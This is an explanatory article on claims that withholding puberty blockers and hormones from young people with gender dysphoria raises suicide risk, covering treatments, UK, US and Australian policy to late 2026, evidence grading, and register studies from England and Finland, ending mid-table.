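# Suicide-risk claims about withholding gender-affirming treatment, and how AI models should answer them

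## The treatments, the terms and where policy stands

Gender dysphoria is lasting distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex. Some young people who have it ask for drugs that suspend puberty, or for hormones that make the body more masculine or feminine. Parents who hesitate often hear that refusing could lead to their child's suicide, and they might ask a chatbot whether their child will die if they say no.

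Death by suicide is rare among young people, including those who attend gender clinics, and suicidal feelings often pass, especially with help. That is reassuring but incomplete. A fuller answer depends on what the drugs do, what researchers count when they study suicide, and how far anyone can trust the results. It also depends on the law, because in many places a parent's yes would no longer be enough to start treatment. (Where a young person may be in danger now, none of this should come first. Emergency services can help, as can crisis lines such as 988 in the United States, Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia.)

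### What the drugs do, and at what age

Puberty blockers are gonadotrophin-releasing hormone (GnRH) analogues, synthetic versions of the hormone the brain uses to start puberty. A steady dose suppresses the pituitary gland's signals to the ovaries or testes, which then make little oestrogen or testosterone, and puberty stops advancing while the patient takes the drug. Doctors also use blockers to treat precocious puberty, which begins abnormally early. *Puberty blockers* (2024), an explainer from the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), notes that the drugs are licensed for that use in young children, but they are not licensed for gender dysphoria.

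People disagree about whether blockers have lasting effects after a patient stops taking them. Human Rights Watch's *NHS England Blocks Access to Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapies* (2026) describes them as widely considered reversible. Gender Clinic News, a newsletter critical of youth transition, quotes the neuropsychologist Sallie Baxendale, who sees no evidence that effects on thinking fully reverse once treatment stops. Puberty itself causes permanent changes, so families who favour blockers feel that waiting has a downside.

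The hormone testosterone, taken as an injection or gel, brings on male characteristics, and oestrogen, usually taken as a patch, gel or tablet, brings on female ones. NHS England's *Clinical Commissioning Policy Proposition* (2026) says patients would generally take either for life. Some of the changes remain even if patients stop, and Bennett, in *Gender-affirming hormone treatment for children halted by NHS*, gives breast growth and a deepened voice as examples.

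"Gender-affirming treatment", or medical transition, covers puberty blockers, hormones and surgery. Surgery is exceedingly rare at ages 13 to 17, according to *The Impact of 2025 State Anti-Transgender Legislation on Youth* (Arrayales and Redfield, 2026). Psychological and family support are separate from these treatments, so a parent can decline the drugs without declining care.

Doctors who prescribe blockers wait until puberty has begun, so patients have mostly been in their early teens, with some as young as 10. Hormones come later, and the NHS in England offered them from around age 16, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical commissioning policy*. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline, influential in American clinics, also gives 16 as the usual age but allows an earlier start in some cases.

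Official documents often use the term "gender incongruence" instead of "gender dysphoria". Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) uses "incongruence" for the mismatch alone and "dysphoria" for the significant distress that some young people feel about it, but NHS England's glossary includes distress in its definition of incongruence. Surveys use a looser category, transgender young people, which covers any respondents who identify that way. Many of them have never been to a clinic, so a figure for survey respondents may not hold for clinic patients, or the reverse.

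### Suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths

Suicidality covers suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. It does not include deaths by suicide, which researchers count separately, using different records.

Suicidal thoughts range from a passing wish not to be alive to serious consideration of suicide, and researchers usually measure them by questionnaire. A suicide attempt is an act of self-harm with at least some intent to die. Researchers ask about attempts directly in surveys, while hospital records include only those that led to treatment. Self-harm without any wish to die is a separate category, but some studies count it together with attempts and so report higher totals. Data on suicide deaths come from coroners and death registers.

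Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicide deaths are different outcomes, and a measure of one can't be used as a measure of another. Far more young people have suicidal thoughts than make an attempt, and most of those who make an attempt do not go on to die by suicide. In most Western countries, girls and young women report more suicidal thoughts and attempts, while boys and men account for most suicide deaths. A survey of suicidal thoughts therefore can't provide a death rate, and a drug that eased those thoughts might or might not prevent deaths. Easing them would still be a substantial benefit to the young person who has them.

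Small studies also can't reliably show whether treatment affects suicide deaths, because these deaths are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in 5,000 dies by suicide each year. A study that follows 300 patients for two years covers 600 patient-years, or 0.12 expected deaths. It would most likely record none whether the treatment worked, failed or did harm. Clinic studies are often about this size, so researchers measure suicidal thoughts or mood instead, and readers then wrongly treat the results as evidence about deaths.

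### Risk, confounding and certainty

Absolute risk is the chance that something happens to a person over a stated period. Relative risk is one group's chance divided by another's. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 young people each year in the general population and 5 in 10,000 in a clinic group. The relative risk is five, but the absolute difference is 4 in 10,000, and 9,995 of every 10,000 patients do not experience the harm that year. Both figures are correct, but a parent who hears only the relative risk will probably overestimate the danger to their child.

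Confounding is distortion that arises when treated and untreated groups differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Suppose 200 young people want hormones, half with mild depression and half with severe depression. The clinic prefers to start with patients who are fairly stable, so the 100 it treats include 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, while the 100 still waiting include 20 mild cases and 80 severe ones. Suppose also that the hormones have no effect, and that a year later 10% of the mild group and 50% of the severe group have suicidal thoughts. The treated group then has 18 patients with suicidal thoughts (8 plus 10) and the untreated group has 42 (2 plus 40), so the hormones appear to have cut the number by more than half even though they did nothing.

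The same error can make a useful treatment look slightly harmful. If the clinic treats the 80 severe cases first and the drug halves the rate of suicidal thoughts in both groups, 21 treated patients will have such thoughts, compared with 18 untreated ones. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, so they value randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug.

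Certainty of evidence is a judgement about how close a measured effect is likely to be to the true one. Most guideline bodies grade it with a system known as GRADE, which the World Health Organization and the review network Cochrane also use. Under the usual rules randomised trials start at "high" and observational studies at "low". Reviewers then mark evidence down for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small numbers, and occasionally mark it up, for instance where an effect is very large. Say a review finds suicidal thoughts in 15 of every 100 treated patients and 20 of every 100 untreated ones, a difference of 5 fewer. The same result would read differently at each level. (GRADE fixes no numerical ranges, so those in the table are only illustrations.)

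| GRADE level | What reviewers believe about the true effect | How to read "5 fewer per 100" |
|---|---|---|
| High | It lies close to the estimate | About 5 fewer |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could differ substantially | Probably near 5 fewer, possibly 2 or 8 |
| Low | It may differ substantially | Perhaps 5 fewer, perhaps none, perhaps 12 |
| Very low | It is likely to differ substantially | Many fewer, no difference, or more than without treatment |

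People on both sides misread the bottom row. "Very low certainty" means that the effect is unknown, so the rating supports neither the claim that the treatment has no effect nor the claim that it saves lives. James Palmer, NHS England's medical director for specialised services, described the position on hormones accurately: "We cannot say if they are harmful or effective" (Sugg 2026, *NHS England pauses new prescriptions of cross-sex hormones for trans youth*). Kurt Miceli of the American campaign group Do No Harm welcomed the pause in new prescriptions and said that no evidence supports hormones for minors, which goes further than the NHS reviews did.

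NHMRC explains low certainty as doubt about the precise size of some benefits or harms. That is fair for "low" certainty but slightly understates the doubt for "very low", where even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. According to the Australian advice, as quoted by Gender Clinic News, blockers "may reduce suicidality behaviours, but the evidence is very uncertain".

### The law and official policy in late 2026

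UK policy was shaped by the Cass Review, an independent study of NHS gender services for children led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass. It reported in April 2024 and judged the evidence weak. The NHS no longer routinely offers puberty blockers for gender dysphoria, and a separate legal ban covers private supply. Ministers introduced the ban as a temporary measure in 2024, and the High Court ruled it lawful that July (DHSC, 2024). In December, ministers made it indefinite on advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, an expert body on drug safety, which found an "unacceptable safety risk" in the way patients were getting the drugs. The government has promised to review the legislation in 2027 (*Ban on puberty blockers to be made indefinite on experts’ advice*).

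The ban applies in all four UK nations. *Making doctors aware of government regulations*, from the doctors' regulator, the GMC, sets out the exceptions. Patients already established on blockers by a UK prescriber can continue, and the drugs remain available for other conditions. The remaining route for new patients would be research, chiefly the planned Pathways trial. The High Court has allowed that trial to proceed, according to OUTinPerth's *UK High Court clears the way for puberty blocker trial to proceed*.

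The policy on hormones is different, though headlines have blurred the distinction. Until March 2026, NHS patients aged 16 and 17 could get them if a national panel of specialists endorsed each referral. On 9 March, NHS England proposed to end this as a routine option for under-18s, opened a consultation that ran to 7 June, and paused new referrals in the meantime. The plan, set out in NHS England's *Clinical policy* (2026), would let patients already on NHS prescriptions continue after an individual review. Human Rights Watch points out that the pause does not apply to private doctors or the health services of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. No final policy appears to have followed. In a letter to the Health Secretary on 5 October, the campaign group TransActual (2026) still called the plan a proposal.

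NHS England based the proposal on evidence reviews that divided the subject into ten combinations of drug and patient group. The reviewers found no evidence on their chosen outcomes for eight of the combinations. They found weak evidence of benefit for the other two, testosterone alone and oestrogen alone in young people seeking a full transition to the other sex. TransActual and its co-signatories object that dividing the subject so finely was bound to leave some categories empty, and that the reviewers left out studies whose patients had taken blockers earlier. Palmer responds that the NHS no longer routinely offers blockers, so results from patients who had both treatments may not apply to those who would have hormones alone. This reasoning is coherent for that narrow question, but asking such a narrow question means that some of the "no evidence" findings reflect how NHS England divided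 the subject, as well as what researchers have studied.

In the United States, the states largely decide whether minors can receive these treatments. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for minors by six votes to three in *United States v. Skrmetti*. The majority held that the law sorts patients by age and by the medical use of a drug, so it had to pass only the most lenient constitutional test. The ruling removed the main federal argument against such laws, though it did not itself ban any treatment.

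At the end of 2025, 27 states had laws that ban or substantially restrict treatment for minors, according to Arrayales and Redfield, though a court order was blocking Montana's. Half of the country's transgender young people aged 13 to 17, about 362,900, live in those states. Most of the laws cover both blockers and hormones. The penalties fall on doctors and range from loss of a medical licence to felony charges. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have instead passed "shield" laws, which protect clinicians and families from legal action begun elsewhere.

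The American Medical Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry and the national associations of psychiatrists and psychologists support access to this treatment. The first two restated their support in November 2025. Critics answer that the evidence of benefit is too weak to justify lasting changes to a minor's body. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons moved towards the critics' position in February 2026, when it found insufficient evidence that the benefits of hormonal or surgical treatment in adolescents outweigh the risks and advised surgeons to wait until a patient is 19. LifeSiteNews' *UK's NHS will stop prescribing transgender drugs for minors*, a partisan report hostile to these treatments, quotes the society's statement.

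Australia's interim national advice, published on 16 November 2026, contrasts with the British policy. NHMRC conditionally recommends that doctors may consider puberty blockers for under-18s who have started puberty, have gender incongruence with or without distress, and are assessed as clinically suitable. The decision is to be shared with parents or carers. A conditional recommendation means that patients may reasonably make different choices, or that the evidence is of low certainty. Consultation runs to 18 January 2027, and the full guidelines, which will also cover hormones, are due in late 2028. OUTinPerth reports that Queensland's restriction on these drugs stands until 2030 and that the Northern Territory also has one.

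Two national health bodies looked at uncertain evidence on puberty blockers and set opposite defaults. NHS England funds a treatment only once it has evidence that the treatment works. NHMRC accepts that a family and its doctors may reasonably choose a treatment whose effects remain uncertain. Its critics at Gender Clinic News complain that it based this position on young people's autonomy and goals for their bodies instead of on mental health.

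## Four claims contained in the suicide argument

Parents usually hear the suicide argument as a single warning that their child may die without treatment. The best-known version is a question that gives them a choice between a living child of one gender and a dead child of the other. Anyone who accepts that choice accepts four claims about how high the risk is, whether treatment lowers it, what happens when doctors or lawmakers refuse treatment, and what will happen to one particular child.

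### Where the wording comes from

The wording was in print by early 2015, when Mary Moss, the mother of a transgender boy, described her choice as "a live son or a dead daughter" in BuzzFeed News' *Advice For America From Parents Who Support Their Transgender Kids*. A parent writing for the ACLU of New Hampshire reached much the same conclusion after reading about suicide rates online.

People on both sides of the debate also report hearing it from clinicians. In Vice's *Do you want a happy little girl or a dead little boy*, a mother recalls that a specialist therapist asked her and her husband that question in about 2007. Their child was four, so drugs were not at issue. The parents bought girls' clothes and started using a different name, and the mother remains grateful. Mosley, a critic of medical transition quoted in Columbia Gorge News, says clinicians asked her parents a similar question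 in front of her. In *Testimony of Kurt Miceli, MD*, Miceli (2026) told a US Senate committee that parents had heard it in clinics across the country, but he cited no survey or record. Some clinicians have probably said it, but personal recollections can't show how many.

Supporters and opponents of treatment have both rejected the wording. Singal (2021), in *Please Write About Suicide In A Responsible Way*, calls it a common reply to parents who raise doubts online. Singal, a journalist, opposes state bans and thinks medical transition is the best option for some young people. He quotes the clinician Scott Leibowitz, who objects that the wording makes frightened parents more afraid when they face a complex decision. Miceli, whose group campaigns against treatment for minors, objects that the evidence doesn't support it.

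When Arkansas was considering a ban on gender-affirming treatment for minors in 2021, a doctor told legislators that children would die if it passed. Singal criticised her for saying so, although he accepts that lack of access to treatment could contribute to suicide in some cases.

### What each claim means

| Claim | What it means | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Young people with gender dysphoria have a raised risk of suicide | Death records for a large group of patients, set against those of their peers |
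| Treatment | Gender-affirming treatment lowers that risk | A randomised trial or, failing that, a large study of similar treated and untreated patients |
| Withholding | Denying, delaying or banning treatment causes additional suicides or attempts | Trends before and after a restriction, set against trends in places without one |
| Prediction | This particular young person will probably die without treatment | A prognostic test that proves accurate in new patients and puts the chance above 50% |

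The risk claim depends largely on who the peers are. Patients might have a higher risk than teenagers in general but the same risk as teenagers with equally severe depression. A comparison with all teenagers would be enough to show that patients need attention, but only a comparison with similarly depressed teenagers could help show that gender dysphoria itself adds to the risk. The figures that parents saw in the BuzzFeed News article measured suicide attempts and the effects of family rejection, not death rates. A parent can also decline a drug without rejecting a child.

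The treatment claim is very hard to test by counting suicides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in every 10,000 untreated patients die by suicide each year and that treatment halves the rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would need about 435,000 patient-years, or 87,000 young people followed for five years. Using insurance claims, Miceli's group counted fewer than 14,000 minors who had any such treatment in the United States between 2019 and 2023.

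Researchers therefore rely on weaker designs. Jackson (2023), in *Suicide-Related Outcomes Following Gender-Affirming Treatment*, reviewed 23 studies of adults and young people, most of which reported less suicidality after treatment. Fourteen were one-off surveys, only five took account of deaths, and only three adjusted for psychiatric diagnoses or mood. Several surveys asked whether people had *ever* had suicidal thoughts. Someone who had such thoughts at 14 and took hormones at 17 would still have to answer yes, even if the hormones had ended the thoughts.

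To test the withholding claim, researchers also need to know what patients do when treatment is withheld. Some will travel for it, some will wait and some will have other care. A ban can also do harm apart from withholding the drugs. Leibowitz told Singal that young people often feel better once a professional takes them seriously, and that this relationship may protect against suicidal thoughts. If a ban closes a clinic and patients lose their therapist, suicidality could rise even if the drugs had never helped.

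The prediction claim fails unless the test is extraordinarily good, because so few patients die by suicide. At the invented rate, 20 of 100,000 patients would die by suicide within a year. A test that correctly identified 16 of them and wrongly flagged one in ten of everyone else would flag about 10,000 people, of whom roughly 1 in 600 would die by suicide that year. Clinicians still need to respond to every young person who talks about suicide, because help can ease suicidal feelings whether or not anyone can predict a death.

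### Why one claim does not prove the next

People often argue that a high suicide risk means treatment is needed, and that refusing it is therefore dangerous. Three hypothetical cases, all using the same invented rate, show why each step needs its own evidence.

**High risk, useless treatment.** Patients die by suicide at a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year, four times the rate among their peers. Half of them take hormones, but their suicide rate is the same as that of the other half. Depression, family conflict and other problems contribute to the risk, and hormones change none of them. The risk claim is therefore true, but the treatment claim is false.

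**A ban on a useful treatment may have no visible effect on suicide deaths.** Suppose treatment halves the annual suicide rate among patients, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A state with 2,000 patients bans it, and half of them get it elsewhere. Among the 1,000 who go without, the ban leads to an average of 0.1 additional deaths a year, or one every ten years. If about 100 young people in the state die by suicide in a typical year, chance alone will often move the total by ten in either direction, so the effect of the ban would be undetectable. A flat trend after a ban would rule out a large rise in deaths, but it wouldn't show that the treatment had no benefit.

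**Three true claims and a false prediction.** With the numbers from that state, the risk is high, treatment lowers it, and the ban causes additional deaths. Even so, 9,998 of every 10,000 untreated patients survive the year, and at the same rate about 998 in 1,000 would survive ten years. It is therefore false to tell a parent "your child will die without this," even though the three claims about patients as a group are true.

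### The argument from precaution

None of this refutes a more careful version of the argument. A parent can accept that her child will almost certainly live and still reason that death is far worse than any side effect, so even a small chance of preventing it justifies treatment. On this reasoning, treatment is worth having if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the reduction in the chance of death, *D* is how bad the death would be and *C* is the expected harm from treatment. If *D* is 100,000 times *C*, *p* only has to exceed 1 in 100,000.

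Parents reason this way informally. In the Maclean's article *Inside the families embracing the new world of gender variance*, a mother who had looked at the statistics asked, "Do you want to risk that?" Waiting also has drawbacks, including the permanent changes of puberty. Eli Coleman, who chaired a guideline committee for the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, told MyJoyOnline that leaving a child's dysphoria unaddressed could be more damaging than addressing it.

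The weak point is *p*, because the evidence is so uncertain that treatment might raise the chance of death instead of lowering it. If a drug is as likely to cause a death as to prevent one, the two possibilities cancel out. A parent who counted only the chance of a death *caused* by treatment could use the same formula to refuse it. Precaution favours treatment only if there is some reason to think benefit is more likely than harm. The studies of suicidality in Jackson's review give supporters a weak reason to think so.

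*C* is also larger for drugs than for the steps some parents had in mind. One mother in the BuzzFeed News article recalled a therapist asking, "What is the worst that could happen?" about hair and clothes, which a child can change back. *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025), a review by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists infertility, sexual dysfunction, weaker bone development and regret among the risks of medical transition.

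The department produced that review under an executive order from the Trump administration, and major medical associations criticised it. According to HHS (2026), the American Psychiatric Association agreed to take part in the peer review, but the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Endocrine Society declined. KFF, a health-policy research group, points out in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Report on Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* that the review itself calls the evidence on harms "sparse". HHS fills some of the gap with what doctors know about how the drugs act on the body. This is reasonable for an effect such as infertility, but it can't show how often the harm occurs.

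Treatment might also displace other care. If everyone expects hormones to resolve a young person's suicidal feelings, nobody may treat the depression that contributes to them. HHS argues that therapists already have established ways to manage suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and it recommends psychotherapy as a less invasive alternative, but it admits that there is little research on psychotherapy for gender dysphoria. The Trevor Project's *New HHS Report on Health Care for Transgender Youth Includes Dangerous Misinformation* calls the proposal conversion therapy under another name, and cites research linking such therapy to more suicide attempts. This objection is serious where a therapist sets out to change a patient's identity, but it doesn't apply to treating depression. A patient can have hormones and treatment for depression together, so displacement is more a risk of bad care than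 an inevitable effect of the drugs.

Precaution can therefore strengthen the case for treatment somewhat, but it can't decide the question alone. The decision also depends on how distressed the young person is, how long the distress has lasted and which bodily changes they want or fear. Singal supports treatment for young people with deep and lasting dysphoria for roughly these reasons, without relying on a prediction of suicide.

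### The exchange in the Supreme Court

The difference between suicidality and deaths came up on 4 December 2024, when the Supreme Court heard *United States v. Skrmetti*, the challenge to Tennessee's ban. Elizabeth Prelogar, who argued for the federal government, said that treatment had "sometimes life-saving" benefits. Justice Samuel Alito later asked Chase Strangio, the ACLU lawyer for the families, whether it reduces the risk of suicide. According to the transcript, Strangio answered that it reduces depression, anxiety and suicidality, which he called indicators of potential suicide. He thought the science clearly established this, though he accepted that people could disagree.

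Alito then read a line from the Cass Review: "There is no evidence that gender-affirmative treatments reduce suicide." Strangio agreed that the studies contain no evidence that treatment reduces deaths by suicide. He said suicide is "thankfully and admittedly" rare and the studies are small, so many record no deaths. He added that long-term studies do show a reduction in suicidality.

Alito had shortened the line. The full sentence, as quoted in The Washington Times (2024), begins with the statement that suicide deaths among trans people of all ages remain above the national average. The Cass Review affirmed a version of the risk claim but found no evidence for the treatment claim. It also linked the deaths to mental illness and complex psychosocial factors.

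Strangio's explanation for the missing evidence was sound, but it did not supply any. It also weakens the more dramatic forms of the suicide argument, because if deaths are rare, no treatment can prevent many of them. His concession was narrow, since he did not say that treatment fails to prevent suicide, and Alito did not ask him whether a ban would cause additional deaths.

Many accounts of the exchange went further than the transcript. City Journal's *ACLU Attorney Confesses Transgender Suicide Claim Is a Myth* treated a lack of evidence for the claim as proof that it was false. The Washington Examiner ran *Tennessee attorney general claims victory in admission of ACLU lawyer*. NH Journal reported that Strangio had conceded that suicide among untreated transgender adolescents "does not happen", when he had said that it was rare. On the other side, Little Village, an Iowa magazine, accused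 Alito of dismissing studies that show the care reduces suicides, although Strangio had not claimed that the studies show this.

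## How high the suicide risk is among young people with gender dysphoria

Strangio told the Supreme Court that suicide deaths are rare, and death records support this, but they also show a higher risk among young people with gender dysphoria. In English clinic records and Finnish national registers, young patients died by suicide at roughly four to six times the rate of their peers. That still meant only 13 deaths a year per 100,000 patients in the English data and 51 in the Finnish. In surveys, a quarter of transgender students in American high schools report a suicide attempt in the past year. This much higher figure is compatible with the death rates because it counts reported attempts among students rather than deaths among patients.

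### What school and online surveys count

The Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs every two years, is more reliable than surveys of volunteers because it draws a nationally representative sample of high school students. In 2023 the national survey asked students for the first time whether they were transgender, and 612 said yes, or 3.3% after weighting. In *Disparities in School Connectedness, Unstable Housing, Experiences of Violence, Mental Health*, Suarez, Trujillo and colleagues compared these students' answers with those of other students, adjusting for race, ethnicity and school grade.

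| In the past 12 months | Transgender students | Other girls | Other boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered suicide | 52.9% | 24.0% | 12.1% |
| Attempted suicide | 25.9% | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Had an attempt treated by a doctor or nurse | 10.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Because the survey included only 612 transgender students, the true figure for attempts could plausibly be from 21% to 32%. The survey can't show why the figures differ. About 40% of the transgender students had been bullied at school, twice the share among cisgender girls, and 11% had unstable housing, compared with about 2% of other students. The survey didn't cover whether students had gender dysphoria or wanted treatment.

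These are the latest figures CDC has reported for transgender students. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), the report on the 2025 survey, shows a fall in suicide attempts among students as a whole, from 9% to 6% according to PhillyVoice's *The mental health of high school students continues to improve* (2026). The report doesn't mention LGBTQ+ students. A CDC official quoted in NPR's *Latest CDC report on youth behavior has some good news* (2026) said the agency had collected data on them and put it online, but he didn't say whether the data covers transgender identity. These sources therefore don't establish whether the improvement extends to transgender students.

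Online surveys of volunteers tend to produce higher figures. *A systematic review on gender dysphoria in adolescents and young adults* (Marconi, Monti and colleagues, 2023) includes an American one in which about half of the transgender teenagers and almost a third of the other teenagers had attempted suicide at some point in their lives. In a large American school survey, 41% of transgender students but only 14% of all students reported a lifetime attempt. The online survey had evidently attracted distressed teenagers, whether or not they were transgender. The school survey's 41% is lower than the "half" that campaigners often quote, but it is still very high.

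In an American survey cited in *Suicide by Clinic-Referred Transgender Adolescents in the United Kingdom* (Biggs, 2022), almost half of those who had reported a suicide attempt later said they had not intended to die. Some questions also count self-harm together with suicide attempts. For example, 44% of one sample of teenagers at England's youth gender clinic said they sometimes or very often "deliberately try to hurt or kill myself". Clinicians there recorded suicide attempts in 10% of a different sample, which also included younger children.

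However, loose wording doesn't explain the whole difference between transgender students and their peers. In the CDC survey, transgender students were 2.4 times as likely as cisgender girls to report any suicide attempt and four times as likely to report one that needed medical treatment, so the gap was wider on the stricter question.

### Deaths among patients of the English clinic

Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, counted suspected suicides among patients of the Gender Identity Development Service (GIDS), the London clinic that then served under-18s from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The NHS trust that ran the clinic had to report every suspected suicide to its board, including those of patients on the waiting list. Biggs searched the board papers and confirmed the count through Freedom of Information requests.

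Biggs found four known or suspected suicides between 2010 and 2020 among about 15,000 patients. Those patients had spent a combined 30,080 years, by estimate, at the clinic or on its waiting list, so the annual rate was 13 per 100,000. The rate for all UK teenagers aged 14 to 17 was 2.7 per 100,000. Because 69% of the clinic's patients were female, and girls have a lower suicide rate than boys, he adjusted the comparison for sex and put the patients' rate at 5.5 times that of their peers.

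Four deaths are too few for a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, is 4 to 34 per 100,000. Biggs also had to estimate some of the patient numbers, and an inquest into the fourth death had not yet been held. He did not count former patients. A later NHS audit that included them found 12 suicides over six years.

The records can't show whether treatment affects the risk. Two of the four patients were on the waiting list, but waiting accounted for 41% of all patient-years, so about two would be expected even if waiting made no difference. Biggs had no data on the psychiatric care of comparable patients elsewhere in the NHS, so he couldn't separate the risk associated with gender dysphoria from that of depression, eating disorders or autism.

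At a much smaller Belgian clinic, five of 177 patients died by suicide, which Biggs converts to an annual rate of 942 per 100,000, about 70 times the English rate. At that rate, GIDS would have had about 280 deaths instead of four. Biggs could not explain the difference, especially as the Belgian patients had scored better on tests of psychological functioning. A rate from such a small group is a poor guide to the risk elsewhere.

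### The Finnish register study, step by step

National registers let researchers follow patients after they leave a clinic and compare them with similar people who never attended one. Ruuska, Tuisku and colleagues (2024) did this in *All-cause and suicide mortalities among adolescents and young adults* for everyone who first attended either of Finland's two gender identity clinics before the age of 23 between 1996 and 2019. They matched these 2,083 patients by age and birthplace with 16,643 other people and followed both groups until June 2022. The patients were on average 18.5 years old at the start, and the average follow-up was six and a half years.

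Seven patients and 13 controls died by suicide, which is an annual rate of 51 per 100,000 among patients and 12 per 100,000 among controls. After adjustment for sex and year of birth, the patients' rate was 4.3 times the controls' (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 10.7). This is good evidence of a raised risk, though its size is uncertain.

The researchers then compared people who had similar numbers of contacts with specialist psychiatric services, not counting the gender assessment itself. In that comparison, the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.8. About 71% of patients had at least one such contact, compared with 26% of controls, and 26% of patients had more than 100, compared with 4% of controls.

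The adjusted confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 4.8, so the patients' suicide rate could have been anywhere from 40% lower than that of controls with similar psychiatric histories to nearly five times as high. This result doesn't establish Ruuska and colleagues' conclusion that psychiatric history "fully explained" the difference. Their study, which included only 20 suicides, didn't detect a remaining difference, but its best estimate was still an 80% higher risk.

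**Gender reassignment.** By the end of the study, 38% of the patients had received hormones or surgery. After the same adjustments, the suicide rate among patients who had received neither was 3.2 times the controls' rate (interval 1.0 to 10.2), and the rate among treated patients was 0.8 times the controls' rate (0.2 to 4.0). The result for untreated patients had a *p*-value of 0.05, above the 0.01 threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. They concluded that reassignment "does not have an impact on suicide risk".

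People with very different sympathies criticized that conclusion. In a response published by the journal, the sociologist Paul Sullins, of the Catholic University of America and the socially conservative Ruth Institute, argued that most researchers would have treated the result for untreated patients as significant. In another, a group led by the physician Carl Streed, which included doctors who provide gender-affirming treatment, said the paper did not contain enough data to support its claim about reassignment.

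The critics are right that the study doesn't show that treatment has no effect, but it also doesn't show that treatment prevents suicide. Ruuska and colleagues never compared treated and untreated patients directly. A rough calculation from their published figures gives untreated patients a suicide rate four times that of treated patients, but the interval for that ratio runs from below 1 to above 20, so chance could easily explain the difference.

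The comparison is also biased in favour of treatment. The researchers identified people on hormones through a reimbursement that patients can get only after a year of use. Someone who died while waiting, or in the first months on hormones, would usually have counted as untreated, and the paper describes no correction for this. Doctors may also have postponed treatment for the patients they were most worried about.

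Louis Appleby, who advises the UK government on suicide prevention, misdescribed these results in an otherwise careful report, *Review of suicides and gender dysphoria at the Tavistock and Portman* (2024). He wrote that the Finnish study found that "suicide risk was reduced after gender reassignment" and that psychiatric treatment explained the improvement. The study did not compare patients' risk before and after reassignment. Psychiatric contacts accounted for much of the gap between patients and controls, but the apparent difference between treated and untreated patients remained after adjusting for those contacts.

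The Finnish study also did not test whether psychiatric care prevents suicide. People with more than 100 psychiatric contacts had 11 times the suicide rate of people with none, almost certainly because the most seriously ill people need the most care. Appleby thinks the evidence on suicide risk is generally poor, but that there are good reasons to think the risk is high. That view doesn't depend on his reading of the Finnish study.

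### The dispute over adjusting for psychiatric illness

The main objection to the adjusted figure is that gender dysphoria may cause psychiatric illness. If untreated dysphoria makes some young people severely depressed, and depression raises their risk of suicide, comparing them with equally depressed people leaves out part of the harm dysphoria does.

What a risk estimate adjusted for depression means depends on what caused the depression. Suppose, as an invented example, that severe depression affects 50% of patients and 10% of their peers, and that the annual suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 among people who have it and 1 per 100,000 among people who don't. The average rate is then 5.5 per 100,000 for patients and 1.9 for their peers, so the patients' risk is nearly three times as high. Adjusting for depression removes the difference. If dysphoria caused all the extra depression, the adjustment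 has hidden a real effect, because dysphoria nearly triples the risk. The death records would be the same if the depression came first and had other causes, but dysphoria would then have no effect on the risk.

Ruuska and colleagues accept that some of the illness may have begun after patients contacted the gender clinics, and so might be part of how dysphoria leads to suicide, but they reply that registers can't show when a disorder really started. Their position is stronger for conditions that dysphoria could not plausibly cause. Biggs gives the example of autism, which begins very early in life and raises the risk of suicide. In one sample, about 14% of GIDS patients had been diagnosed with autism, compared with about 1% of pupils in England. Something other than dysphoria therefore probably causes at least part of the crude difference.

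Survey data suggest that depression may not fully explain the higher risk. Marconi and colleagues include a study of 1,425 Finnish pupils aged 15 and 16, in which those with a transgender identity had about 11 times the odds of severe suicidal thoughts. Adjusting for depression reduced this to about six times, and adjusting for rejection and bullying by other pupils reduced it to about five. That last estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 22, and the study measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths.

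The effect of dysphoria itself may lie between the Finnish study's adjusted ratio of 1.8 and its crude ratio of 4.3, but the study can't show where. The crude ratio is the relevant one for the risk claim, because a young person with both dysphoria and severe depression is at the same risk whichever condition causes it. The adjusted ratio matters more when doctors decide what to treat, and it gives them a strong reason to look for psychiatric illness in every patient.

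### Newer and larger registers

A much larger but less specific Swedish study, *Nationwide estimates of all-cause and cause-specific mortality among individuals with gender dysphoria* (Clark, White and colleagues, July 2026), followed 9,038 people with a diagnosis between 2001 and 2023. It measured deaths from external causes, a category that combines suicide with accidents and homicide. Patients born male died from these causes at 3.2 times the rate of women in the comparison group and 2.5 times the rate of men. For patients born female, the ratios were 2.2 and 1.5.

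These results are consistent with a raised suicide risk, but Clark and colleagues did not report suicide separately or adjust for psychiatric illness. Their patients entered the study at an average age of 24.5, so many were adults.

*Transgender Identity and Suicide Attempts and Mortality in Denmark* (Erlangsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) used Danish records of more than 6.6 million people aged 15 or over from 1980 to 2021. Clark and colleagues report that the suicide rate was 3.5 times as high among transgender people as among others, and the rate of suicide attempts was 7.7 times as high. An earlier Swedish study found a 19-fold difference in suicide, but its patients had undergone surgery between 1973 and 2003, so that figure is a poor guide to the risk for teenagers at gender clinics today.

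### From a rate to one patient's risk

Following 1,000 patients for five years gives 5,000 person-years, so the expected number of deaths among them is the annual rate per 100,000 divided by 20.

| Group | Annual suicide rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths among 1,000 people over five years |
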